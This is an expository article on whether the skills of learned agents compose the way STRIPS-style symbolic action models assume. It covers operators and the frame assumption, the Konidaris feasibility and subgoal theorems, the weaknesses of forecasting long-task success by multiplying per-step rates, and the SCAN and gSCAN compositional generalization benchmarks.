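# Do the skills of learned agents combine the way symbolic action models assume?

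## What STRIPS-style action models assume about skills

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Most planners use an action model, which describes each action by the conditions it needs and the facts it changes, so that a program can compute the result of any sequence. The best-known format for these models comes from STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Today "STRIPS" usually refers to the format rather than the program.

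Most of today's agents, including language models, web agents and many robot controllers, learn their skills from data, and nobody writes down what each skill requires or changes. If these skills still combine the way an action model assumes, a tester can check each one separately and predict what combinations will do without running them; otherwise, every new combination needs its own test.

### The three lists

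*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the world by a set of logical formulas and each action by an operator. The planner may use an operator only if its precondition follows from the current formulas. Each operator also has a delete list of formulas that might no longer be true after the action and an add list of formulas that become true. For example, the operator for pushing an object requires the robot and the object to be at the starting place, deletes those two facts, and adds that both are at the destination.

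Take a kitchen robot that has to put a cup away in a drawer. Six facts are enough for the job, and three operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDrawer | drawer closed, hand empty | drawer closed | drawer open |
| PickUpCup | cup on table, hand empty | cup on table, hand empty | cup in hand |
| PutCupInDrawer | cup in hand, drawer open | cup in hand | cup in drawer, hand empty |

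To apply an operator, the planner checks the preconditions, strikes out the delete list and writes in the add list:

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

- Start: drawer closed, cup on table, hand empty
- After OpenDrawer: drawer open, cup on table, hand empty
- After PickUpCup: drawer open, cup in hand
- After PutCupInDrawer: drawer open, cup in drawer, hand empty

The same calculation rules out the other orders. If the robot picks up the cup first, its hand is full, so one of OpenDrawer's preconditions is not met. Of the six orders in which the robot could try each action once, only one satisfies every precondition, and we can work this out without running the robot. Three operators give 59,049 possible sequences of ten actions, and the three rows of the table are enough to determine which of them are valid.

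The rows are short because an action's effect list includes only the facts the action changes. OpenDrawer has no entry for the cup, so in the planner's model the cup is still on the table. This is the frame assumption, that anything an action's effect list does not mention stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained why they wanted it in a technical note written while the program was still under construction. An earlier planner by Cordell Green treated planning as pure theorem proving, so it needed a special axiom for every relation that an action did not affect (for example, that an object stays put when the robot drives off). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties require almost M times N such axioms. The kitchen example would need a manageable ten, because it has eighteen pairs of action and fact and the operators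 change eight of them. With a hundred actions and a thousand facts, the number would be close to 100,000.

### What the format takes for granted

A STRIPS-style operator is correct only if its skill works in every state that meets the preconditions. The preconditions of PickUpCup are that a cup is on the table and the hand is empty. They don't specify where on the table the cup stands, whether the handle faces the wall, or whether the cup is wet. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) defines a symbol as the name of a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether the robot is in one of them. Under this definition, "cup on table" covers an enormous number of camera images, and the skill has to succeed from all of them.

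A skill's effects must also be the same however the robot reached the current state. After OpenDrawer, the planner records that the drawer is open but not how it was opened. With a real drawer, a weak pull leaves a gap of ten centimetres and a strong one a gap of forty. Both count as open, but the cup may fit through only one of them. Some agents' behaviour also depends on their own history. A language model whose input includes its earlier steps, for example, can act differently in two situations that look identical from outside.

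The skill must also change nothing that its lists omit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The cup's location changes and the tea-pot's doesn't, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon moves too. Similarly, if opening a drawer jolts the table and knocks the cup over, PickUpCup fails even though OpenDrawer did everything on its list.

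In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson recalled assuming that only one action could occur at a time, that nothing changed except through the planned actions, and that actions took effectively no time. They called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". When Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner had predicted, so they added a monitor that ran alongside the plan. For each point in the plan, the monitor computed which facts the remaining steps depended on. After every action it checked whether the goal already held, then whether the facts needed for the last step held, then those for the last two steps, and so on backwards. It resumed the plan at the first match, and if nothing matched, the system made a new plan. For example, if the cup slips from the gripper back onto the table, the facts needed for PutCupInDrawer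 no longer all hold, but those needed for PickUpCup followed by PutCupInDrawer do, so the robot picks the cup up again.

In 1971, Fikes and Nilsson told readers to distinguish the operator, which the planner applies to a description of the world, from its "action routine", which moves the motors. The assumptions above are all about how well the two match, which is an empirical question even when a careful programmer has written both.

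### Conditional and probabilistic effects

Later formats loosened some of these assumptions. The committee of a 1998 planning competition published PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which became the standard notation for action models. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, with no advice on how to plan in it. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) replaces the delete list with plain negation and keeps the frame assumption, but also allows effects that depend on the situation. In its briefcase example, moving the briefcase also moves whatever is inside, so someone who wants the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home must take the paycheck out first. A plain STRIPS operator has a fixed list of effects, so it cannot express "everything inside". A PDDL action can specify that every object in the briefcase moves with it. The same kind of clause would cover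 the spoon, but only if the modeller anticipated that case.

The 2004 planning competition added actions with probabilistic effects. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes PPDDL, an extension of PDDL for actions such as "pickup" that can have different outcomes from the same state. Each possible outcome has a probability, and if the listed probabilities sum to less than one, the remainder is the probability that nothing changes. One example combines a conditional effect with a probabilistic one. Dunking a package in a toilet defuses the bomb if the bomb is in that package, and clogs the toilet with probability 0.05. In the kitchen, PickUpCup might have the effect "with probability 0.95, cup in hand".

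Neither extension relaxes the assumption about history. Younes and colleagues define the meaning of a PPDDL problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of each outcome depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A robot that has fumbled three times on the way to the cup is therefore assigned the same 0.95 probability as one that has not.

### A trained skill comes without lists

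A skill here is a behaviour that an agent can carry out as a unit, such as opening a drawer or filling in a form. A trained agent carries it out using a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot skill by its policy, a condition for stopping, and an initiation set, which is the set of states from which the robot can carry out the skill. They assume that the robot can tell whether it is currently in that set, but not that it knows the whole set in advance. This is a serious gap for planning, because choosing the first action requires knowing whether PutCupInDrawer will be possible two steps later, in a state the robot hasn't reached yet.

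Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) assume even less in *SkillWrapper*, a system for learning symbolic descriptions of robot skills. They treat skills as black boxes that the robot may attempt in any state, observing only the resulting state and whether the attempt succeeded. They note that a human expert typically has to supply the preconditions and effects, which is difficult when the skills constrain one another. A skill's effects can also vary with the state. Going to a desk brings objects within reach only if there are objects on the desk, so this one skill needs two operators.

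A precondition is also either true or false, but a trained policy may pick up a cup nearly always from the middle of the table, fairly often from the edge, and hardly ever from behind the kettle. Using "cup on table" as the precondition imposes a sharp cutoff on a success rate that varies by degrees. How that rate varies depends on the training data, and it may not drop where a human concept such as "on the table" ends.

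### Two senses of composition

"Composing" skills can refer to either of two abilities. The first is understanding a new combination of known parts. For example, an agent that has learned to put cups in drawers and plates on shelves understands an instruction to put a plate in a drawer. The second is carrying out known skills one after another, as in the cup-and-drawer plan. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) makes a similar distinction between functional composition, which combines components into a single policy, and temporal composition, which chains skills in time. It found no work that had combined the two.

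STRIPS operators have parameters, so an operator for putting *any* object in *any* container covers a plate as well as a cup. Operators can also be chained, because each one applies to the state that the update rule produces from the previous action. A trained agent can learn to apply a skill to new objects without learning to chain it with others, or the reverse.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports on SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In training, each object appeared in three of five regions of the workspace, so the model saw every object and every region but not every pairing. It succeeded in 44% of trials on the familiar pairings and in none on the unfamiliar ones, where the arm usually no longer approached the right object. This failure of the first ability occurred within a single pick, with no chain of skills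 involved.

*APT* (2026) keeps the actions the same and changes only the wording of the task. Two robot models each completed either of two tasks more than 80% of the time. Both could also do the tasks in succession when the instructions came one at a time, in either order. But when the experimenters used a single prompt to ask for the tea bag to be put in the box and the box then closed, one of the models, π0.5, tended to keep putting objects into the box and never moved on to closing it. Its difficulty was therefore in interpreting the combined request, not in doing one task after the other.

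*Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) isolates the opposite case. Its two-armed robot was trained on every type of skill but not on the arrangement being tested. For example, a routine demonstrated with the left arm first may be tested with the right arm first. The instructions specify the arrangement for each arm, so the test measures only whether the robot can execute it.

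### The product rule

If skills chain as the format assumes, a tester can forecast success on a long task from tests of its steps. Call the event that step *i* succeeds Sᵢ. For a task of *n* steps, all of which must succeed, the chain rule of probability gives

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

This holds for any agent and any task. Each factor is a step's success rate *given that the actual preceding steps have succeeded*, starting from whatever states those steps leave behind. It is of little use for forecasting, because measuring the later factors requires running the task.

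The product rule replaces each factor with a rate measured separately. The tester sets up a kitchen with an open drawer and a cup already in the gripper, counts how often PutCupInDrawer works, does the same for the other skills, and multiplies the rates. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and twenty give about 36%. The rule assumes only that the separately measured rates equal the conditional ones. This holds in a PPDDL model if every operator has one fixed chance of success wherever its preconditions hold.

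Suppose each of the three kitchen skills succeeds 95% of the time when tested alone, which gives a forecast of 0.95³ ≈ 86% for the whole task. When testing the last skill, the tester always opened the drawer fully by hand. The robot leaves it half open one time in five, and then the cup goes in only half the time. The last step's real success rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 rather than 0.95, and the whole task succeeds about 78% of the time. Independence between steps is not quite enough to make the forecast accurate, although the assumption is often stated that way. If the robot left the drawer half open *every* time, the steps could be independent and the forecast would be even further off.

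Multiplying per-step success rates can also underestimate how often a long task succeeds. Suppose every step succeeds 100% of the time in half of all kitchens and 90% of the time in the other half. Each skill then averages 95% in separate tests, yet a ten-step task succeeds 67% of the time rather than 60%, because a run that has completed nine steps is probably taking place in one of the easier kitchens. Retries also raise the success rate. If a failed step leaves things as they were and the agent gets one more attempt at the same odds, 95% per step becomes 99.75%, and ten steps come to nearly 98%. In the 2004 competition, the best planner overall ignored the probabilities and replanned, though Younes and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many problems that were ordinary planning tasks with some noise added. Whether real agents succeed more or less often than the product of their per-step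 rates has to be measured, on long tasks and on tasks divided into milestones.

### Three questions about a symbolic model

The wrong prediction caused by the half-open drawer can be fixed by splitting the symbol "open" into "half open" and "fully open" and giving PutCupInDrawer a different chance of success in each. The model then predicts the correct 78%. Other symbols can be split in the same way, but in the limit every state that makes a difference has its own symbol, and the model is a table of everything the agent does.

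Konidaris and colleagues answer a precise version of the question whether a symbolic model of an agent exists. They work out which sets of states a model must represent with symbols for a planner to distinguish workable plans from unworkable ones.

An action model must also be small enough to be useful. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. Once it has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four true-or-false facts are enough for planning, whether the robot is a dot on a small grid or a real machine with cameras and motors. By contrast, if the result of an action in a kitchen depended on a hundred drawer positions and ten thousand places for the cup, there would be a million combinations, without counting the different ways to grip the cup.

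The last question is whether the model *predicts combinations that nobody has tested*. Yang and colleagues split this into soundness and completeness. A model is sound if its plans correctly predict what the skills will do, and complete if it has a matching plan for every sequence the skills can carry out. A robot with an unsound model starts plans that fail, and one with an incomplete model gives up on tasks it could have done. A table of past runs can be accurate about every run it records and still have no row for a new sequence. A compact model can also make wrong predictions. The three kitchen operators are about as compact as a model can be, but they are wrong about every cup with a spoon in it.

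## The exact condition under which symbols can describe learned skills

Splitting "open" into "half open" and "fully open" repaired the kitchen model because a cup fits easily through one gap and often not through the other. More generally, a symbol has to separate two states whenever the difference affects which skills can come later. Konidaris and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It relies on two things about each skill (an "option", in reinforcement-learning terms): its initiation set and its image, which is the set of states the skill may leave behind when the agent starts it from a given set of states X:

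Im(X, skill) = all states in which the skill has a non-zero chance of ending, from some start in X

If the robot opens a closed drawer and the resulting gap can be anywhere from 10 to 40 centimetres, the image of OpenDrawer contains all of those widths, even the rare ones.

### The feasibility theorem

Konidaris and colleagues call a plan feasible if the agent is certain to be able to carry it out. The agent must always be in a state where the next skill can start, whatever state it began in and whatever the random outcomes of earlier skills. They treat the goal as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states, so checking that a plan is feasible also checks that it reaches the goal.

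According to their first theorem, a planner that can represent each skill's initiation set and compute images can decide whether any plan is feasible. The proof is a procedure that uses the set of start states, Z₀, and the initiation sets of the plan's skills, I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ.

1. Check that Z₀ lies wholly inside I₁.
2. Compute Z₁ = Im(Z₀, skill 1) and check that it lies wholly inside I₂.
3. Compute Z₂ = Im(Z₁, skill 2), check it against I₃, and continue until Zₙ₋₁ has passed the check against Iₙ.

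If every check passes, the agent can never get stuck. If a check fails, the image contains a state from which the next skill cannot start. Images contain only states that the agent can reach, so some run of the plan gets stuck there. The plan is therefore feasible if and only if each image lies inside the next initiation set. If the cup needs a gap of 15 centimetres and OpenDrawer occasionally leaves only 10, the cup-and-drawer plan is infeasible, even if it works 99 times in 100.

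This shows that precondition symbols and an image operator are sufficient for planning. Konidaris and colleagues argue that they are also necessary, since any other correct test must produce the same result for every pair of successive skills. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014), which contains an earlier version of the proof, notes that a shortcut also works in some environments, for example if every skill happens to flip a set of bits showing which skills can run next. But for any such shortcut, it is possible to construct an environment in which it gives wrong answers. The symbols and operator are therefore necessary for methods meant to work in every environment, though a particular kitchen may allow something simpler.

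Even if each skill's image overlaps the next skill's initiation set, the whole plan may never work. Suppose a robot has three skills: turning to face the bedroom door, walking through whichever door it faces, and making coffee, which it can do only in the kitchen. Walking can follow turning, and making coffee can follow walking, because some of the doors lead to the kitchen. But the robot can never carry out all three in sequence, because turning and then walking always takes it to the bedroom. If each image is instead contained in the next initiation set, the skills can run in sequence, because the check at each step covers every state the earlier steps could have produced.

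Roboticists knew the containment condition long before anyone used it to define symbols. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) describes a controller as a funnel that takes many starting states to a few final ones. One controller can follow another if the outlet of the earlier funnel fits inside the inlet of the later one, an idea the paper traces to work by Burridge and colleagues in 1999. More recently, Yang and colleagues based their definition of a correct model for black-box skills on the same two kinds of set, starting states and final states.

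The procedure gives the correct answer even when the skills are clumsy, random or badly trained, but the theorem does require the state to include everything that affects what happens next. If an agent acts on its own history, the state must include that history. When this condition is met, a symbolic model of a set of skills always exists in principle, though it is much less certain that anyone could write it down. The model exists because a symbol is only a name for a set of states, and every image is such a set.

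### When the image has no simple description

Konidaris and colleagues describe a worst case in which a skill sends each state in its initiation set to a different, arbitrary successor. The only way to describe the skill's image is to list the successors, and with continuous states the list is infinite. The skill is deterministic and may be useful, but it has no compact action model.

Realistic skills can come close to this. A robot that uses a motion planner to grasp objects can start only if a collision-free path exists, which depends on the exact layout of the scene. The final position of its hand may depend on its starting position or on the height of a shelf. Konidaris and colleagues call this problem "fundamental and intractable" and expect any practical system to rely on approximations.

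The same difficulty arises with neural skills. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) presents an agent that learns skills as neural networks, along with a model that predicts each skill's effects on a list of abstract features. These predictions are not enough to chain skills, because they give only the new features, and predicting the next skill's effects may require the full underlying state. The agent therefore also learns to sample plausible full states that match the predicted features.

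### Skills that end in the same place

The image is simple when a skill's outcome doesn't depend on where the skill starts. Konidaris and colleagues define a skill's effect set as all the states it could end in from anywhere in its initiation set, and give two conditions under which a planner can use this fixed set in place of the image.

- **Strong subgoal condition:** the image equals the effect set, whatever set of states the skill started from.
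- **Weak subgoal condition:** the image may be smaller than the effect set, but using the effect set instead never changes the answer to a containment check.

Moving a hand over a button meets the weak condition but not the strong one. A hand that comes from the left stops slightly to the left of the button's centre, so its final position depends on where it started. But the robot can press the button from either side, so the difference doesn't matter.

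Whether a symbol is precise enough depends on the robot's other skills. Suppose the kitchen robot's PickUpCup skill sometimes grips the cup by its handle and sometimes by its rim, depending on where the cup stood. If the robot can only put cups in drawers, either grip works and "cup in hand" is an adequate symbol. If its owner adds a pouring skill that needs the rim free, "cup in hand" becomes too coarse, even though PickUpCup hasn't changed. Learning a new skill can therefore make a previously correct action model wrong. Konidaris and colleagues make a related point with two robots in the same room. One drives to the middle of a wall and needs symbols such as "at left wall", while the other follows walls until it reaches a corner or a door and needs symbols for corners.

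If all skills meet the weak condition, planning reduces to finding a path through a graph. Each skill is a node, and an arrow runs from one skill to another if the first skill's effect set lies inside the second's initiation set. Twenty skills require 400 comparisons, which are enough to determine which of the roughly ten trillion possible ten-step sequences can be executed. The STRIPS format is meant to provide this saving, and here it follows from a testable property of the skills. However, the agent can plan only for goals that contain some skill's entire effect set.

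Many skills fail both conditions as they stand. In the paper's example, a skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing can end in any of several rooms. Its effect set includes all of them, so the graph would have no arrow from this skill to making coffee, even when the robot is facing the kitchen door. The remedy is to partition the skill by where it starts. "Walk through the kitchen door" and "walk through the bedroom door" become separate skills that share a policy, and each ends in one predictable place.

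How often partitioning will make a skill meet the subgoal condition is a matter of judgement. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) describes the condition as "not overly restrictive", because robots commonly use feedback controllers that correct errors until they reach a target. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) makes the same claim but adds that many skills don't meet the condition until they are partitioned. Partitioning can also produce many parts. Konidaris and colleagues imagine an office robot that would have to learn separately what happens when it picks up each object in each location. With 50 objects and 20 locations, that one skill would have a thousand parts.

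### From partial effects to STRIPS operators

In a room full of objects, a skill that sets the *whole* state to a fixed outcome is implausible, since opening a drawer doesn't put every cup in its place. Konidaris and colleagues therefore define an abstract subgoal skill, which drives some of the state variables to a target and leaves the others alone. The variables it changes are its mask. Its image has two parts:

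Im(X, skill) = Effect(skill) ∩ Remainder(X, skill)

The remainder is the set X without any restrictions on the variables in the mask. For example, suppose X is the set of states in which the drawer is closed and the cup is on the left half of the table, and the robot runs OpenDrawer, whose mask contains only the drawer's position. The remainder is "cup on the left half, drawer in any position". The effect set is "drawer open, cup anywhere". Their intersection is "drawer open, cup on the left half".

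Dropping restrictions corresponds to the STRIPS delete list, intersecting with the effect set to the add list, and keeping everything outside the mask to the frame assumption. According to the 2014 paper, all STRIPS-style planners implicitly assume skills of this kind. The frame assumption is therefore a claim about how skills behave, and it can hold for some skills but not others.

A program can write the action model from the initiation sets, effect sets and masks without further data. It first groups the state variables into factors, so that exactly the same skills change every variable in a factor. It then creates symbols for the values that each skill can give to each factor. Finally, it writes the operators, whose preconditions are the combinations of symbols whose states all lie inside the skill's initiation set.

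*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the result with a row of six bulbs that an agent can touch. Bulb 1 always lights up when touched. Bulbs 2 to 5 light up only if the bulb before them is already on, and bulb 6 lights up and switches all the others off. The procedure produces six symbols and six operators, none with more than one precondition. For instance, the operator for bulb 3 requires bulb 2 to be on and adds the fact that bulb 3 is on.

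The model stays this small only if each skill's effects on different factors are independent. Suppose a robot puts down a tray holding a cup and a spoon. Each may end up anywhere along the counter, but the spoon is always right beside the cup, and separate facts about the two positions can't express that. When a skill's effects on several factors depend on one another, the program needs a symbol for every subset of those factors, so ten of them can require about a thousand symbols. Konidaris and colleagues call the worst case "potentially disastrous".

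They first tried the method in the continuous playroom, a simulated room with a light switch, a bell, a ball, two buttons and a monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and 33 continuous variables describe its situation. Each of its twenty skills either moves the eye, hand or marker over an object or interacts with an object. To make the monkey cry out, the agent must throw the ball at the bell while the music is on and the lights are off. The button that starts the music works only with the lights on, so the agent must start the music before turning the lights off. The program reduced the 33 variables to six factors and twenty symbols in about half a second. A standard planner then needed less than three milliseconds to find a thirteen-step plan that works for every arrangement of the room.

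However, the researchers wrote these initiation and effect sets by hand, knowing in advance that they could partition all the skills to meet the weak condition. When they had a program learn the sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples per skill, the learned sets were unsuitable for building the model. The hand stops within 0.05 units of a button, and the button works within exactly the same distance, so the true sets only just pass the containment check. One learned initiation set ended at 0.046 on one side, an error large enough to rule out a plan that works every time.

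### Replacing sets with probabilities

Sets have two disadvantages for learned skills. They treat a one-in-a-thousand outcome like a common one, and they leave no room for uncertainty about where a boundary lies. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2015), in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, replaced them with probabilities. The set of start states becomes a distribution, which records how likely each state is. The initiation set becomes a function giving the probability that the skill can start in a given state. The image becomes the distribution of states after the skill has run. The probability that the agent can carry out the whole plan is then

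P(plan) = ∏ⱼ ∫ P(skill j can start in s) × Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds

Here Zⱼ₋₁ is the distribution of states that the earlier skills leave behind. The formula averages each skill's chances over those states, then multiplies the averages. This is the chain rule of probability with a method for computing its factors. The product rule has the same form but replaces Zⱼ₋₁ with whatever starting states the tester prepared.

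The difference can be large even for two skills. Suppose PickUpCup and PutCupInDrawer each succeed 95% of the time from prepared starts. The product rule gives 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Now suppose 20% of successful pick-ups leave the cup crooked in the gripper, which puts the robot outside the initiation set of PutCupInDrawer. A trained policy will usually still attempt the task from there, so say it succeeds 20% of the time.

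- PutCupInDrawer after a real pick-up: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80
- Both skills in sequence: 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

The true success rate is 76%. Repeating the separate tests a thousand times would not reveal the error, because both 95% rates are correct for the starting states the tester used. The version with sets is no better as a forecast, because it classifies the plan as infeasible when some pick-ups end outside the next skill's initiation set.

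*Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) computes, for every ordered pair of skills, the probability that one can start immediately after the other. If each skill's end states have the same distribution wherever it started, multiplying these probabilities along a plan gives the correct forecast, so a tester with twenty skills would need to examine only 400 pairs. But pairs are not enough for skills that leave part of the world unchanged. In the kitchen plan, PutCupInDrawer comes straight after PickUpCup, yet its success also depends on how far OpenDrawer pulled the drawer out two steps earlier.

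### A computer game and a real robot

The probabilistic version let Konidaris and colleagues learn the symbols from experience. In their Treasure Game, a character climbs ladders, flips handles to open doors, fetches a key and brings back treasure. The character has nine skills, such as "go left" and "jump right". Using 4,000 randomly chosen executions, the learning system split these skills into 39 versions according to where they started and what they changed. In one version of "jump left", the character starts on top of a block and lands on a ledge about half the time and on the floor otherwise.

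With the finished model, a planner could solve the whole game, which takes at least 42 skill executions, in under a fifth of a second. The model had 345 rules for nine skills, far more than a hand-written one would need. Many of these rules covered situations that cannot occur, such as climbing down a ladder from a spot filled with concrete. The system's data contained no failures in those situations, so the model did not rule the skill out.

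The robot experiment used a two-armed machine on wheels, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch. The switch controlled a light in the cupboard that, when on, was too bright for the robot to see the bottle. From 167 skill executions, which the researchers selected by hand for even coverage, the system reduced camera, map and joint data to twelve operators. A planner then took about five milliseconds to work out how to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard door and then went back for the bottle. Nobody had programmed the skills with the constraints that made this order necessary. The robot couldn't open the cupboard with the bottle in its gripper, and the open door would have blocked the switch.

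This is good evidence that a learned symbolic model can predict a combination that the robot has not practised as a whole. But the researchers demonstrated only two such plans, this one and the return trip, which is too few to estimate how often new combinations work. The model also contained mistakes. In one operator, driving to the cupboard flips the light switch about 4% of the time, an error caused by a flaw in the compressed camera data for a single run.

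### Skills chosen to fit the model

The robot's skills were also unusually well suited to symbolic description, because the researchers had programmed them by hand. Unless the robot was holding something, every skill ended by returning the arms to the same stowed position, which removed one of the main ways a skill's end state could depend on its start state. The robot used printed markers to detect when it could use a handle or reach the bottle. The researchers also gave it a simple memory for things it couldn't see, such as a bottle behind a closed door, because its state would otherwise have lacked information that the next skill needed.

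Oddi and colleagues came closer to the case of a trained agent by applying the procedure to skills that a robot had taught itself. But they chose the learning system because its skills reliably reach a goal from any starting state, and they used data from a skill only after it had stopped failing. They also avoided using neural networks to represent the initiation and effect sets. Constructing symbols requires dropping the restrictions on one variable while keeping the rest, and there is no easy way to do this with a network's thousands of weights, even if the network classifies states well. Their results show that the procedure works on self-taught skills that already have the right form, but not how many ordinary trained policies have that form.

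Engineers can train skills to fit together. Konidaris and colleagues recommend skills that start from as many states as possible and end in as few as possible. The system in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains the first skill in a simulator, runs it many times and saves the exact state after each success. It then trains the next skill from those saved states and repeats the process for each later skill. *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition* (2026) instead leaves the trained skills unchanged and searches for starting configurations from which the whole sequence succeeds.

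Both methods can make a particular sequence work, but an action model requires more than that. If a robot learns to put cups away only after its own OpenDrawer skill has run, it practises only with the gaps that skill leaves. If a different skill or a person opens the drawer, the gap may be one the robot has never practised with, and its success rate in the original sequence no longer applies.

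## Recombining known commands: SCAN and the tests that followed

Before an agent can chain skills to carry out a command, it has to work out which skills the command requires. A STRIPS operator has variables, so it covers new combinations, such as a plate in a drawer. Whether neural networks generalise this way has been disputed since 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*.

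Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences goes with the ability to understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might, because they would have learned each phrase separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that a mind that can assemble the parts in one order can assemble them in another. A neural network doesn't have to represent John, the girl and loving separately, so neural networks in general don't explain why the two abilities go together. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes the dilemma this left for defenders of neural networks: a network without such parts should fail at tasks that require recombination, and one that succeeds may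 only be implementing a symbolic system.

Some defenders replied that human thought is less rule-like than this, while others designed networks with explicit parts. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026), Paul Smolensky accepted that symbolic systems get systematicity almost automatically, while networks need ingenious design to achieve it. His design multiplies a vector for each role, such as the one who loves, by a vector for whoever fills it, so the "John" vector is the same whether John loves or is loved.

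### Twenty rules and 20,910 commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test for recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time. In the test, called SCAN, a network reads a command word by word and then writes out a sequence of actions. The commands use a vocabulary of 13 words. There are 102 short commands, such as "walk" and "jump opposite left twice", and joining any two of them with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102 × 102, for a total of 20,910.

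Twenty rules determine the correct actions for all of them. Take "jump opposite left after walk twice":

1. "x after y" means y first and then x, so the agent must do "walk twice" and then "jump opposite left".
2. "x twice" means x and then x again, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.
3. "x opposite left" means two left turns and then x, so "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.

The full answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. The training data contained commands and action sequences but not the rules. Lake and Baroni trained 180 network designs on each of several splits of the data, which differ in the commands held back for testing.

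| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80%, chosen at random | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | those needing up to 22 actions | those needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands without it | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands without it | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

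Performance on the random split was strong. One network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got 93% of the rest right. But nearly all the pieces of those test commands had appeared in training, in other combinations.

In a typical run, the network with the best overall record was right on only two of the 7,706 commands that combine "jump" with other words. It had learned to repeat walking, running and looking when a command included "twice", but not the general rule that "x twice" means x and then x again, whatever x is. The same gap appeared in its internal representations, where "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to "look", out of a possible 1, while "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbour.

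"Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". Even so, a network that had almost mastered "turn left" handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on joined commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". SCAN's twenty rules therefore model the task perfectly, but a model of this network would also need a list of exceptions.

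A system that works by rules should also acquire "jump" all at once. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38%. It was 78% with 16 combinations and 88% with 32.

The length split tests whether the same update rule applies at step 30 as at step 3, which action models also assume. Even when the researchers told the best network how many actions to produce, it solved only 60% of the longer commands.

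Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" split gives a network little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore held back combinations such as "jump around right", whose individual words the network had seen in many other commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably better on this test but still did not learn the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation.

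### An agent in a grid world

A SCAN command calls for the same actions wherever the agent is. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), a test in which the right actions also depend on the scene. The network is given a command and a six-by-six grid that contains an agent and some objects. Which circle counts as "small" depends on the other circles, and objects of the two larger sizes are heavy, so the agent must push them twice to move them one square.

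In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. An answer counts as correct only if every action matches.

| What training left out | Recurrent network (Ruis and colleagues) | Transformer (Qiu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 98% | 100% |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55% | 100% |
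| Red squares as targets | 24% | 99% |
| Calling a size-2 circle "small" | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a size-3 square | 93% | 100% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0% | 0% |

Pushing a size-3 square most closely matches an operator with variables. Both networks had pulled such squares in training and had pushed circles and cylinders of the same size, and they applied the two-push rule to the new case.

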